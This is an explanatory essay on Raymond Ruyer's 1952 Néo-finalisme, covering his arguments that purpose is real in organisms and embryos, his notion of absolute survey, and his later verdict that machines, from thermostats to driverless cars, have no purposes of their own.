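# Raymond Ruyer's Néo-finalisme (1952) and his case against minds in machines

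## What is Néo-finalisme, and how does it argue that purpose is real?

*Néo-finalisme* (1952) is a work of metaphysics by the French philosopher Raymond Ruyer. Ruyer argues that purpose is a real feature of nature, not only a way people describe their own actions. In his view, a bee storing honey and an embryo growing a stomach both act for an end, just as a cook does when making a meal.

Finality (*finalité*) means directedness at an end or purpose, and a finalist holds that some things in nature really act for ends. Mechanism is the opposing view, that parts acting on neighbouring parts fully explain a thing. Ruyer usually describes such action as *de proche en proche*, "step by step". Fruteau de Laclos (2017), in *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer*, points out that Ruyer applied the term "mechanism" even to Einstein's relativity, in which an object follows its line through space-time from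 point to point. Cybernetics, named by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its standard example is feedback, as in a thermostat, which uses its own results to correct its course. Such a device seems to aim at something, although every part works mechanically.

Ruyer (1902–1987) came from Plainfaing in the Vosges, trained at the École normale supérieure in Paris and spent nearly all his career at Nancy. According to Smith (2017), in *Raymond Ruyer and the Metaphysics of Absolute Forms*, he turned down a move to the Sorbonne because he preferred Lorraine, where he kept in touch with many scientists. He began as a mechanist, and his 1930 thesis, *Esquisse d'une philosophie de la structure*, treated matter, life and mind alike as structures in space. Within a few years he had reversed this view and decided that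 material structure is only the outward appearance of something subjective in itself. Vaillant, in *Raymond Ruyer, l’impatience métaphysique*, notes that for a while this awkwardly required even a stick or a brick to have its own subjectivity, and that Ruyer had to retreat from that claim.

Embryology completed a conversion that Ruyer had already begun. He lectured on "the psychological and the vital" in 1938, and a 1939 article compared the growth of living forms to a melody that follows a theme. German forces captured him in 1940 and held him in Oflag XVII-A, a camp for officers in Austria, where the prisoners ran a makeshift university and the embryologist Étienne Wolff was among the lecturers. Ruyer wrote three books there. Fruteau de Laclos records that one was a "treatise of metaphysics", which became *Néo-finalisme*.

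The core of the book is therefore older than Wiener's *Cybernetics*, but Ruyer must have reworked it after his release, since the published text cites R. G. Collingwood's *The Idea of Nature*, which appeared in 1945. *Mind Over Matter* (2024), a blogger's chapter-by-chapter reading, quotes a passage on calculators from page 9 of the English edition, where Ruyer says that "the machine borrows its sense from the man who built it". Robots and electronic brains appear much later, around pages 165 to 173 of the French edition, according to *La finalidad del mundo*, an early Spanish discussion by a follower of Thomas Aquinas. There Ruyer argues that anyone who explains an organism by comparing it to a machine has explained one purpose by another, since somebody designed the machine. He was reading about cybernetics by then, since *Ruyer, la pensée de l’espace* cites an article he published on information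 and cybernetics in the same year as the book, 1952. But none of the book's twenty chapter titles mentions the subject, and the book discusses machines mainly to clarify its account of organisms.

According to its table of contents, *Neofinalism* (2016), the English edition of Ruyer's book, begins with two chapters that establish and describe purposive activity in human beings and two that extend it to living bodies. Chapters 5 to 7 cover the nervous system, the brain and the embryo. In the middle of the book, Ruyer asks what sort of unity a conscious being has and where its ends and themes exist, if not in space. Chapter 14 extends the answer to atoms and molecules. He then challenges rival theories in five chapters, giving neo-Darwinism the most space, and the last chapter is on theology.

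### The axiological cogito

Descartes looked for a truth he could not doubt and found it in his own thinking (*cogito*, "I think"). Ruyer wants an equally self-confirming truth about purpose and value, so his cogito is "axiological", from the Greek for "worthy". He builds on an argument by Jules Lequier, a nineteenth-century French philosopher, that anyone searching for a first truth is already free, because a search requires freedom. Ruyer adds, as *La finalidad del mundo* summarises, that to be free in this sense is to work towards an end under a norm, in this case the rules of honest inquiry. Lequier's searcher is therefore also acting for a purpose.

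The argument itself occupies a few lines on page 7 of the English edition. It turns on the French word *sens*, which covers both meaning and direction and which the translator renders as "sense". Ruyer crosses two things a speaker might be with two things the speaker might say:

1. I am a mere set of processes, and I affirm that my activity has no sense.
2. I pursue ends, and I affirm that my activity has no sense.
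3. I am a mere set of processes, and I affirm that my activity has a sense.
4. I pursue ends, and I affirm that my activity has a sense.

Both versions in which the speaker is a mere set of processes fail, because in Ruyer's view a set of processes cannot affirm anything. *La finalité-harmonie* (Conrad, 2017) explains that to affirm something is to put it forward as true, and truth is a value, something a person can reach or miss, whereas a chain of chemical effects in a brain just happens. The version in which the speaker pursues ends while denying all sense also fails, since making the denial is itself an attempt to get something right. Only the fourth version remains. Alfred North Whitehead, the English philosopher, had made a similar joke about scientists whose purpose is to prove that they have no purposes. Ruyer thought the two arguments equivalent but his own more decisive, because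 it requires only that the opponent mean something.

This argument works against someone who says that nobody ever has a purpose, but few mechanists say so. Most hold that purposes exist and consist of physical processes, much as a storm exists and consists of moving air. Such a mechanist will reject Ruyer's first elimination and reply that some sets of physical processes, including human beings, do affirm things. To rule that out, Ruyer needs the premise that physical processes, however complicated, only have effects and never succeed or fail, which the cogito relies on but does not prove.

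At this stage Ruyer claims only that at least one being in the universe, man, has a sense. He then asks whether the "I", a centre of meaningful activity, can stand alone in the void like a "metaphysical foundling". Vaillant treats this question as the starting point of Ruyer's mature philosophy. Ruyer thinks the answer is obviously no. Human beings came out of nature, so nature must already contain something of the kind. Conrad describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Philosophers of mind usually ask how purpose is possible in a mechanical world, and Ruyer asks what the world must be like, given that purpose exists. The question is fair, but it leaves the answer open, since a family line can acquire traits that its first members lacked, and a mechanist will say that purpose is one of them. Ruyer dismissed "emergence" as a word standing in for an explanation, so he needed a more direct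 argument from purpose in people to purpose in bodies.

### From saucepans to stomachs

Ruyer uses cooking to argue that bodily organs have a purpose. Cooking softens and breaks down food before we eat it, and the stomach continues the same work, so fire took over part of a job that the human gut once did alone. A saucepan plainly has a purpose, and Ruyer concludes on page 19 of the English edition that we cannot grant purpose to the utensils and deny it to the digestive organs.

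A single example could be a coincidence, so Ruyer gives a series. Animals store fat and sugars in their bodies. Bees store honey, and other animals store food, by instinct. Arctic hunters cache meat, and people make jam and accumulate wealth. At each stage a living thing stores something for later, first in an organ, then in something it builds by instinct, and finally in an object it can put down and pick up again. Smith adds webs, dams and nests as examples of the middle stage, and says that only detachable tools have an evolutionary history of their own.

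Ruyer insists on interpreting the series by starting with people making jam. They know what they are doing, and he argues that we can learn from their case what was happening in the others. Someone who looks only at fat can call it chemistry and, with "some bad faith", he says, might explain honey that way too.

One objection is that if the stomach is a tool, it needs a toolmaker with a brain, presumably a supernatural one, whom Ruyer mocks in a borrowed phrase as a "gaseous Vertebrate". He replies in chapter 5 that an organism builds its nervous system before using it, so building cannot in general depend on having a brain. He argues that the brain lets an animal extend its purposes to things outside its body, and calls it an "organ of transport" for purposive activity rather than the source.

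This reply disposes of the heavenly engineer if building a nervous system is purposive, which the kitchen argument had to show. That argument moves from a shared function to a shared kind of cause. Fire can stand in for part of the gut, so the two do the same job, but they could still have come to do it in quite different ways.

### The dispute with natural selection

Darwin's theory supplies one such way. Bodies vary, and the ones that digest better leave more offspring. Over time, this produces stomachs that look planned but, unlike saucepans, need no maker.

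This answer was less settled in the France of 1952 than it is now. *Problem of Evolution*, an article from the 1950s, describes biologists as facing the old conflict between Darwin and Lamarck in the light of new facts, and criticises the zoologist Lucien Cuénot's 1951 treatise for its dogmatic confidence in genetics. Reynolds and Roffe point out that philosophers of Ruyer's generation worked with biology that predated the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953.

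Ruyer first tries to catch biologists in the kind of contradiction he had used in the cogito. He asks how anyone could have invented anaesthetics if consciousness has no effects. In Chapter 4 he gives biological parallels. Sexual reproduction works like a lottery that keeps males and females in balance, which Ruyer sees as chance put to use. Some organisms suppress their own normal functioning to escape a danger. Others hide, such as the lionfish, whose stripes disguise its eye, and the butterfly fish, which has a false eye elsewhere on its body. Ruyer asks how a mere collection of chemical reactions could disguise the fact that it is a single animal.

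These examples are weaker than he supposed. The British geneticist Ronald Fisher had explained the balance of the sexes in 1930. When one sex is scarce, parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren, so the numbers even out. In the lionfish example, something does have to recognise the shape of a fish, but the predator does that, and it eats the lionfish it notices.

Chapters 16 and 17 contain a better objection. Ruyer says that selection can sort variations but cannot account for the creative ones that produce a new organ or a new basic type of animal. He had felt this since his schooldays in Épinal, when he held a maple seed and could not believe that pure accident had given it the shape of a little helicopter. Conrad explains the principle with a draught that happens to blow scattered pages into the right order. The order lasts only if somebody sees it, values it and shuts the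 window. Chance produces organisation when something captures the results, and Ruyer made the general point in 1956 that pure fluctuations never create organisation by themselves.

A Darwinian can accept the principle and say that reproduction does the capturing. An animal with a slightly better gut survives and passes it on, without anyone there to select it. Ruyer's 1956 wording almost allows for this, since he grants that an order might be maintained by its own "self-consistency", a notion he admits he still has to define. The part of his objection that survives is that selection requires organisms that already develop and reproduce. This is correct, and it moves the argument from the history of species to the growth of the individual. Whether growth needs a purpose to guide it is a separate question, and Ruyer bases his answer on the embryo.

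### What is new in neofinalism

Traditional finalists tended to start from the claim that the universe had a goal or a designer, and work down from there. Smith says Ruyer's finalism is "neo" because it starts more modestly, from the undisputed fact that people make cooking pots on purpose, and the rest has to follow from that. Ruyer moves from purposes in the world to the purpose of the world only in his last chapter, and his earlier argument takes no premises from it.

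The other novelty is the kind of purpose Ruyer has in mind. He separates finality as intention from finality as harmony. Intention is the familiar kind, in which a person has an idea, chooses means and carries it out. He calls it "spoken" finality because it is the kind people express when they say what they mean to do tomorrow. In harmony, a theme guides the activity and becomes definite only as the activity goes on, as when a musician improvises. There is no prior plan and no planner separate from the work. Ruyer's own image is a keyboard that finds the right chords without a pianist. He regards harmony as primary and intention as a secondary technique that humans have added to it.

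The distinction lets Ruyer answer David Hume. In his dialogues on religion, Hume asked what we gain by saying that a mind ordered the world, since something must then have ordered the ideas in that mind. If ideas can arrange themselves, perhaps matter can too. Ruyer agrees that order comes from within, but only in some things. Objects on a table never tidy themselves, but as a person sees them, they fall into an arrangement that depends on whether the person wants to work at the table or admire it. Ruyer holds that self-ordering belongs to fields of consciousness, and therefore to every being he thinks has one, with or without a brain.

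Ruyer also requires that the result be capable of success, so he refuses to count Leibniz as a real finalist. In one of Leibniz's accounts of creation, possible things press towards existence and the weightiest combination comes to exist. Ruyer sees this as a balance of forces, no more purposive than a heated liquid settling into hexagons, because the maximum is only the point where the process comes to rest and an end has to be worth reaching.

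*La finalidad del mundo*, written from a Thomist position, accepts most of this but rejects the conclusion. Ruyer describes human purpose as inventive work that anticipates a result. The paper argues that if acting for an end involves such work, things without knowledge can act for an end only if an intelligence directs them, as an archer aims an arrow, and so nature needs an intelligence outside it.

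Ruyer can answer that the archer is one more case of spoken finality. The objection still exposes a weakness, because both of his main arguments begin with intention. The cogito starts from somebody making an assertion, and the kitchen argument from somebody who wants dinner. But he ascribes harmony to the stomach, so he has to show that human intention is itself a special case of harmony. The best support for this comes from art. Conrad says that a painter who has announced a theme has not yet painted anything, and that much of what the picture is about is settled while painting it. This is a believable account of painting, but it fits less well with cooks who follow a recipe. If having the recipe in mind is what makes their work purposive, comparing the stomach to them gives no reason to ascribe purpose to it.

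## Why did Ruyer think living things form themselves and are conscious?

Ruyer's main evidence for purpose in the body comes from experiments on embryos. Embryologists found that a young embryo can often survive being cut in two and still produce a normal animal, whereas neither half of an unfinished machine would work after such a cut.

### The embryo experiments

In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch took sea urchin embryos that had just divided into two cells and shook the cells apart. He expected each cell to grow into half a larva, but each could grow into a small, complete one.

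In *There Is No Subconscious*, a late essay published posthumously in 1988, Ruyer recounts how Hans Spemann, another German embryologist, got a similar result by tying a fine loop around newt eggs. When the loop cut through the middle of the grey crescent, a pale area on the animal's future back, each half became an embryo. A looser loop produced an animal with two heads and one tail.

Spemann also swapped patches of tissue between newt embryos at the gastrula stage, when the hollow ball of cells folds inwards to form layers. In an early gastrula, tissue that would have become skin became brain when he moved it to the site of the future brain. In a late gastrula, it still became skin. In 1924 he and Hilde Mangold grafted a small piece of the dorsal lip, where the infolding begins, onto the belly side of another embryo. A second, nearly complete embryo grew there, largely from the host's cells.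 Spemann called the dorsal lip the "organizer".

Ruyer describes the young embryo as equipotential, meaning that its regions can still take on different roles. The Online Dictionary of Intercultural Philosophy's *Raymond Ruyer* describes three stages in his account of how the embryo loses this freedom. In presumption, an observer can predict what a region will become, but a graft can still change it. In determination, the region's future becomes fixed, although no change is visible yet. In differentiation, the organ takes shape. The process runs from the general to the particular, so a region first becomes committed to "foot", then to "left foot", and finally grows into this left foot, with its own size and position. The American embryologist Ross Harrison had found something like this order in salamanders around 1920, when he moved tissue that was bound to form a limb but could still form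 a left or a right one.

However, part of an embryo could form a whole one only if it contained the right material. When Spemann's loop left the whole grey crescent on one side, the other half produced only a lump of belly tissue with no nervous system. *Experimental Embryology* (1909), a textbook from before Spemann's grafts, had already concluded from earlier experiments that the egg contains definite substances that the main organs need, but not a separate particle for every inherited trait, because experimenters can divide it too easily for that.

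### Themes and triggers

Ruyer thinks these results rule out a plan inside the egg. A plan laid out in space has parts, so half the egg would contain half the plan. Driesch had reasoned similarly and concluded that a non-material agent, which he called an entelechy, directs each embryo. Ruyer rejects the idea that each embryo has its own life force. He appeals instead to a theme, which, like a melody, is never wholly present at any moment. He calls themes "trans-spatial" because they guide events in space without having a location there. He also calls them "mnemic", or memory-like, because each newt embryo repeats what earlier newts did.

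In the 1930s several laboratories found that dead organizer tissue could still make a host grow nervous tissue, and so could unrelated chemicals, including the dye methylene blue. A dye does not contain the design of a nervous system, so Ruyer concludes that the organizer and these chemicals are triggers, or "invokers". They call up a theme, much as a few milligrams of vanillin might bring back someone's memories of a provincial childhood.

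His best example is an exchange of tissue between frogs and newts. Newt larvae have a pair of rod-like balancers on their heads, while frog tadpoles have suckers. When experimenters grafted undifferentiated frog tissue onto the head of a newt embryo, the tissue grew suckers, and newt tissue on a frog's head grew balancers. The graft's new position determined the general kind of organ it would form, and its own species which one. Ruyer compares the graft to a child told to recite a poem, because the instruction prompts the child without supplying the words.

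Žukauskaitė (2025), in *Raymond Ruyer*, identifies a tension here between finalism and preformationism, the doctrine that the adult already exists in the germ. Ruyer wants the embryo to improvise. But a theme must be quite detailed to specify suckers rather than balancers, and the more detailed it is, the more it resembles the plan he rejected.

### Can biology explain this without themes?

Ruyer rejected the obvious alternative, that the graft's memory consists of its genes. Reynolds and Roffe's *Captivated by life* collects the arguments he gave over the years. He granted that genes might make a liver a cat's liver rather than a man's. But the cells of an embryo all have the same genes, so he thought that genes could not explain why some cells become a liver and others a paw. He also said that a missing gene can spoil an organ just as a missing tool can spoil a house, but that neither the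 gene nor the tool is the builder. He pointed out, too, that genes do not correspond one to one with parts of the adult body.

Biologists accept the last point. The argument about livers and paws lost its force in 1961, when François Jacob and Jacques Monod showed how proteins in bacteria switch genes on and off. Cells with the same genes can differ because different genes are active in them. This also explains the frog and newt grafts. Signals from the host's head switch on the genes for an attachment organ, and frog cells have only the frog version of those genes.

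Later discoveries explained why a dye could imitate the organizer. In the 1990s biologists found that the organizer releases proteins, including noggin and chordin, that block a signal called BMP. The outer cells of a gastrula tend to become skin if they receive BMP and nervous tissue if they do not. A substance that disrupts this signal can therefore turn them into nervous tissue, even if it is otherwise unlike the organizer.

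It is harder to explain how half an embryo can form a whole animal. In frogs, BMP activity is high on the belly side and low on the back, and cells develop according to the level around them. A smaller embryo will have the right proportions only if the level at each point depends on *x*/*L* rather than on *x* alone, where *x* is the distance from the back and *L* is the length of the whole axis.

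Bruno Reversade and Edward De Robertis found part of the mechanism in 2005. When BMP activity falls, cells on the back make more of a related signal, ADMP, which restores the activity. When the researchers blocked ADMP and three BMPs together, the embryos could no longer regulate, and nervous tissue formed throughout the outer layer. In 2008 Danny Ben-Zvi and colleagues showed that chordin also carries BMP towards the belly. In their mathematical model, this transport and the feedback on ADMP together keep the pattern in proportion to the embryo's size.

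Ruyer doubted that molecules "blind" to one another could produce a harmonious form. Alan Turing published an answer in 1952, the year *Néo-finalisme* appeared, showing mathematically that two substances can form spots or stripes in a uniform tissue if they react together and spread at different speeds. In the simplest version, one substance boosts production of both itself and an inhibitor, which spreads faster. A small random peak then grows, while the inhibitor prevents other peaks nearby. In 2014 Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues found evidence that a network of this general type spaces the digits in a mouse's paw, so at least part of Ruyer's "foot" can develop step by step.

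Work on electrical signals between cells comes closer to his idea of organic memory. A piece cut from the middle of a flatworm normally regrows a head and a tail. Michael Levin's laboratory briefly blocked the channels through which the cells exchange charged particles, and some pieces grew two heads. When the researchers cut these worms again without further treatment, the pieces regrew two heads, although their DNA sequence had not changed. Ruyer was right that a body can retain a pattern that its genes alone do not determine. But the researchers altered this pattern by changing the physical state of the tissue, whereas Ruyer held that organic memory is not a material trace.

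A defender might reply that signals only work within an overall scheme, as Ruyer argued, and that the scheme still needs explaining. Biologists can answer that the scheme is the network of genes and signals, which natural selection has shaped over many generations. The defender could then accept the network and say that it calls up themes. This fits Ruyer's view that a theme needs a permanent foothold in matter, a *pied-à-terre*, to act. But then an experimenter who alters the foothold will always appear to have altered the theme, and no experiment could distinguish a change in one from a change in the other.

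The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made a similar complaint about Ruyer's earlier *Éléments de psycho-biologie*. He praised its scientific information but rejected its explanations in terms of potential, finality and mind, and held that only experimental science could supply such knowledge. Ruyer answered him in *Lettre à Jean Piaget du 16 oct. 1965* (2021). Readers can agree with Piaget about the embryo without sharing his low opinion of philosophy. Biologists still have much to learn about how organs get their shape, but the explanations they have found do not use themes.

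### Functioning and forming

Ruyer also draws a more general contrast between functioning and forming. A machine functions once somebody has finished building it. An organism is never "fully assembled", he writes on page 147 of the English edition, because it "incessantly 'forms itself'". Reynolds and Roffe give examples from his later book, *The Genesis of Living Forms* (1958). The lungs form before they work, but the heart works while it is still forming. An adult hand seems finished, yet it keeps growing nails and replacing its molecules.

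Organisms do continually rebuild themselves, and this description does not depend on themes. A biologist can accept it and explain the rebuilding by chemical processes. Ruyer goes further because he thinks whatever forms itself must in some way be present to itself as a whole. He bases this claim on what it is like to see.

### Seeing without a second eye

Someone looking at a tabletop needs eyes some distance above it, but once they see it, the whole surface is present at once in their visual field. If a mind had to look at this field as the eyes look at the table, it would need an inner picture of its own, then a further viewer for that picture, and so on forever. In chapter 9 of *Néo-finalisme* (pages 90 to 103), Ruyer concludes that the visual field is present to itself as a whole, without anyone looking at it. He calls this "absolute survey" (*survol absolu*) because, unlike an ordinary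 survey, it has no vantage point.

According to Conrad, Ruyer thought we find this so hard to accept because we move our heads and bodies to see things better. We then wrongly imagine the same arrangement inside the mind, with a self standing in front of its perceptions. To avoid this mistake, Ruyer wrote "table, seen" for the perception, with a comma, so that it would not sound like an object with someone looking at it. In his late essay he adds that if we stood back from our visual field as we do from a picture, we would see its edges, but we never do.

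The regress is a sound argument against an inner viewer, but philosophers have drawn different conclusions from it. Daniel Dennett also rejected the inner viewer, but argued that the brain works in many places at once and never assembles a single scene. Ruyer needs a further premise, that the field really is as unified as it seems. Most people would grant this about their own experience, but it is harder to accept about living things in general.

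### From the visual field to the embryo

The amoeba, a single-celled animal, digests food without a stomach and reacts to its surroundings without nerves. Smith reports that Ruyer also credited it with habits, learning and conditioned reflexes. Biologists have since confirmed that some single cells gradually stop responding to a harmless stimulus, although they still disagree about conditioning. Ruyer takes the amoeba's unified behaviour as evidence that it surveys its own form. He says the same of the embryo, which starts without a brain and builds one as it develops.

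Ruyer therefore distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. Primary consciousness is the presence of a living form to itself, without any image of the outside world. Secondary consciousness arises when sense organs impose the shapes of outside objects on the brain. He describes it as "the primary consciousness of the cerebral areas" (p. 98), not a different substance. When we close our eyes, we still have a dark visual field, which he takes as a hint of what consciousness is like before the senses add anything.

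Ruyer thought that primary consciousness has no separate owner. When Spemann tied a loop around a newt embryo and it became two, Ruyer says, it was as if someone had tied a cord around a canvas and got two canvases and two painters.

He also compares the embryo to a craftsman so absorbed in a task that he notices nothing else. This is how he explains late grafts that keep building an organ in the wrong place. He says they look mindless because they are conscious only of their task. This makes his theory too accommodating, because no graft result could count against it. If a graft adapts to its new position, he sees a conscious being responding to the whole, and if it fails to adapt, he sees a conscious being absorbed in its work.

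Another problem with the inference from sight to embryos is that Ruyer assumes the brain's self-presence comes from its being living tissue. The evidence favours a different explanation, that it comes from how the brain is organised. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains most of the brain's nerve cells, yet people who lose it remain conscious. Under deep general anaesthesia the cortex stays alive, but the visual field disappears so completely that the person doesn't even see darkness. Ruyer can reply that only secondary consciousness has stopped and primary consciousness continues. But the visual field was his example of self-presence, so he now has to claim that self-presence survives without it, which nobody can confirm from experience.

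Ruyer also treats two kinds of unity as one. Colours and shapes in a visual field appear together, while the cells of an embryo act together. Chemical signals can coordinate cells without anything appearing to them. The philosopher Renaud Barbaras, whom Reynolds and Roffe discuss, argues that even if an embryo has primary consciousness, Ruyer still has to explain how a form's presence to itself could become awareness of something else, such as a table.

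### Forms and aggregates

Ruyer ascribes consciousness only to absolute forms, which hold themselves together by absolute survey. Everything else is an aggregate, whose parts only act on one another from outside. Limestone is an aggregate, although each of the countless molluscs whose shells formed it was an individual. Smith gives the example of a crowd moving through a city. Seen from the air, it flows around obstacles like a liquid. The laws of fluids may describe its movement very well, but we learn nothing from them about the people in it. Ruyer also classes machines as aggregates.

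A soap bubble and a resting amoeba may both look round, but only the amoeba holds itself together as an individual. Ruyer accuses traditional physics of studying crowds of molecules and then treating their statistical behaviour as the nature of the individual molecule.

Ruyer places molecules among the forms because of how their atoms bond. In water, the hydrogen and oxygen atoms share electrons. Sauvagnargues (2025), in *The Organizing Dynamism and Its Egg*, quotes his remark that the hydrogen atoms are not "to the side of" the oxygen atom. The molecule is a new unit, and Ruyer thinks its internal bonds resemble the unity of a visual field. Quantum physics supports the claim that a molecule is not just a set of separate atoms placed side by side. But physicists calculate its bonds from the charges and motions of electrons and nuclei, and the calculation doesn't imply that the molecule is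 present to itself.

Ruyer thought there was no sharp break between molecules and living things, partly because of viruses. Chemists had crystallised a virus in 1935, and he wrote that the gap between a molecule and a bacillus was no greater than the gap between a bacillus and a vertebrate. Dahiya (2025), in *Viral Memory and The Philosophy of Morphogenesis*, adds later experiments in which viruses reassembled themselves after chemists had taken them apart, and compares these with the experiments of Driesch and Spemann. The comparison can also count against Ruyer, because biochemists explain the reassembly by how the pieces of the virus fit and stick to their neighbours. A form can therefore restore itself through the kind of local action that he thought insufficient.

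Ruyer did see a difference between atoms and organisms. An organism's memory is detachable, meaning that countless later individuals can take up the same theme. An atom doesn't need such a memory because its activity never stops, so it never has to begin again.

### Was Ruyer a panpsychist?

Panpsychism is the view that mind, in some form, is present throughout nature. An essay in La Vie des idées (2021) applies the label to the view Ruyer reached after giving up his early mechanism, and describes neofinalism as that view applied to biology. Conrad also uses the word, and Ruyer wrote in his late essay that "panpsychism is true".

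Smith disagrees with the panpsychist reading. He admits that Ruyer sometimes talks like a panpsychist, but notes that *Néo-finalisme* calls it "obviously absurd" to think that a molecule has the same kind of unity as an organism. On page 162 Ruyer says he wants to find what atoms, organisms and psychological consciousnesses have in common, which is absolute survey and activity, rather than define atoms as either of the other two. Smith argues that "panpsychism" presupposes an outdated hierarchy from matter to life to mind, and then extends mind to the lower levels. In his reading, Ruyer reduces none of these to another, and replaces the hierarchy with the division between forms and aggregates.

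Smith is right that Ruyer did not think molecules have thoughts or perceptions like ours, but few panpsychists think they do, and many also deny that rocks and crowds have minds of their own. The panpsychist label does not depend on the late essay alone, since *Néo-finalisme* says on page 98 that there is at root only one mode of consciousness, the primary kind. Smith's reading would also weaken Ruyer's case that embryos are conscious, because if absolute survey is a general kind of unity and consciousness is just one case of it, an embryo could have absolute survey without being conscious. If absolute survey is consciousness, Ruyer is a panpsychist, and he needs a better reason than the visual field for finding it in embryos and molecules.

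## How do these ideas lead to the 1954 verdict on machines?

Two years after *Néo-finalisme*, Ruyer published *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* (1954), a book on the machines that Wiener and his colleagues were comparing with living things. He hoped such machines would relieve people of mental drudgery, as engines had begun to relieve them of physical drudgery. He objected only to what he called "ambitious cybernetics", the doctrine that people are machines of the same kind.

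Ruyer concluded that computers cannot "freely create information", any more than a lever can produce work from nothing. Matthew Segall uses this claim against today's language models in *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* (2026). About purpose, Ruyer wrote that "something transcendent, in man and beyond man, will always frame his industrial machines". Ashley Woodward quotes this line in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla* (2023), using the English translation of the book that he and three colleagues published in 2024.

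Ruyer revised the book in 1967 without softening the verdict. He added a last chapter, "The Problems of Cybernetics in 1967". Gagnon (2024), in *Ruyer and his Elements towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, describes an added dialogue in which Ruyer complains that cybernetics considers an organism explained once random assembly could have produced it, and ignores how the first rudiment of an organ gets its structure. Ruyer's joke that the genetic "program" is a book everyone calls interesting and nobody can read probably dates from the revision too, since biologists adopted that phrase only in 1961. He also cut some passages, which the translators have restored in bold square brackets. One claimed that the organisation of the early universe, considered as information, had no significance for its later organisation.

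### Framing

Although no part of a thermostat aims at a warm room, somebody chose the setting because they like to be warm, and they will be pleased or annoyed by the result. Ruyer calls this conscious intention at the start and end of a machine's operation "framing". Blanchard (2016) explains in *Ruyer et le transhumanisme* that Ruyer placed framing and framed activities on different levels, so that no amount of extra regulation turns one into the other.

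With the terms of *Néo-finalisme* filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A being acts for an end only if the theme of its activity is present to it as a whole while the parts unfold.
2. Only an absolute form, which holds itself together by absolute survey, can have a theme present to it in this way.
3. A machine is an aggregate, whose parts act on one another only from outside.
4. So a machine has no ends of its own, and the ends it serves belong to whoever frames it.

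The premises show at most that a machine has no ends of its own. Limestone is also an aggregate, and it serves no one's ends, so Ruyer needs a further argument to conclude that a machine's ends belong to someone else. He draws it from his 1952 account of tools as extensions of the organism. In a passage Blanchard quotes, he describes machines as organic in form but not in matter. On this account, a thermostat extends the body's own control of its temperature, much as a saucepan extends the work of the stomach, and so it has a real purpose that belongs to the organism.

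Ruyer's point goes further than the common observation that machines don't build themselves. Even if a factory of robots built more robots, he would say that the whole factory still worked step by step and that somebody had to frame it.

Ruyer added a reason in 1958, which Gagnon summarises. A person who reaches for a cup has all the possible paths of the hand present together in the visual field and can choose a good one, whereas a regulator only settles into balance. This difference in behaviour no longer separates people from machines, because a route planner compares many complete routes before the car moves and picks the best by whatever measure its users prefer. Ruyer could answer that the routes are never present *together* to the planner, which only compares numbers, but that answer relies on absolute survey again.

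The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar verdict in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953) without Ruyer's metaphysics. Ten years earlier, Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had argued that feedback is enough for purposeful behaviour, using a target-seeking torpedo as one example. Jonas replied that the torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it and has none of its own. An animal has its own purposes because it has needs. It must keep eating to stay alive, whereas a torpedo can lie in storage for years, so the animal has a stake in what it senses and does.

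Jonas's version is easier to defend, because biologists can observe metabolism, whereas nobody can observe absolute survey in another being. Unlike Ruyer, Jonas had no reason to attribute purposes to molecules, since they don't feed. A machine that had to act to stay in existence would also be a harder case for him than for Ruyer.

### The driverless car

In 1954, Ruyer imagined a driverless car steered by radar or photoelectric cells, with a sound detector to control its speed. He found it hard to conceive of a single button marked "maximum speed according to the circumstances" that would leave everything else to the machine, although he thought technology might come ever closer to it.

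Such a car keeps to its lane by feedback. It measures its distance from the centre, steers to reduce it and measures again. That distance counts as an error only because somebody wants the car in the lane. Ruyer then imagines people who fear machines expecting the car to follow a programmed route while its owner stays at home, then to choose among roads that a guidebook calls scenic, and finally to explore the roads and decide for itself which are scenic. He thought these fears "entirely childish". Woodward grants that image recognition could now pick out scenic roads by some set of criteria. But the car would find them for its passengers to enjoy, and Woodward thinks it absurd to imagine that the car wants to see the view.

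Woodward also reported that Tesla still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and he cited a crash rate of 9.1 per million miles for self-driving cars, against 4.1 for human drivers. By late 2026 this evidence was out of date. In 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, began selling rides to the public with nobody in the driver's seat, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 a week. A passenger who enters a destination and sits back has something very close to Ruyer's button. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found about 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

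Woodward had already said that supervision was not the real test. He suggests that Ruyer would change his mind only if the car went for a drive by itself, just for fun. But it is unclear how anyone could tell. Some twenty robotaxis from the company Cruise once gathered at a San Francisco intersection for no obvious reason, and few people concluded that the cars were doing it for fun. If no behaviour could show that a car has purposes of its own, better cars could not refute Ruyer, and the failings of older ones were never evidence for his view.

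### What behaviour can show

Ruyer sometimes tied his theory more closely to what machines can do. Woodward notes that Ruyer found it difficult to imagine machines succeeding at crosswords, translation or chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a program called Dr. Fill won the main American crossword tournament in 2021, and machine translation is now routine.

These failures matter because Ruyer seems to have thought that such tasks required a grasp of meaning. If systems without themes can do these tasks, the tasks don't require themes. Ruyer can accept this and say that only people care about the result, but then he can't use performance as evidence for themes in animals either.

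Ruyer relied on that evidence in a 1964 book on animals and symbols. Claparède-Petitpierre (2023), in *Le servo-mécanisme et l'amibe*, sets it against the work of Gregory Bateson, a British anthropologist who used cybernetics to describe the mind. A kicked dog runs away on its own energy, so for Bateson the kick works as information rather than as a push. Bateson located the mind in whole loops of such information, including those that run through a woodcutter, his axe and the tree. Ruyer objects that the dog's flight is also unlike a knee-jerk reflex, because the dog flees by any means it has, whether running, swimming or crawling. Insects that have lost several legs immediately coordinate the remaining ones in a new way. Ruyer calls such responses thematic rather than automatic because the aim stays the same while the movements change.

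In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues built a six-legged robot that could do something similar. After they damaged one of its legs, it tried out gaits it had collected in simulation and was walking well again in under two minutes. The insects adapt faster, but the robot also kept its goal and changed its means.

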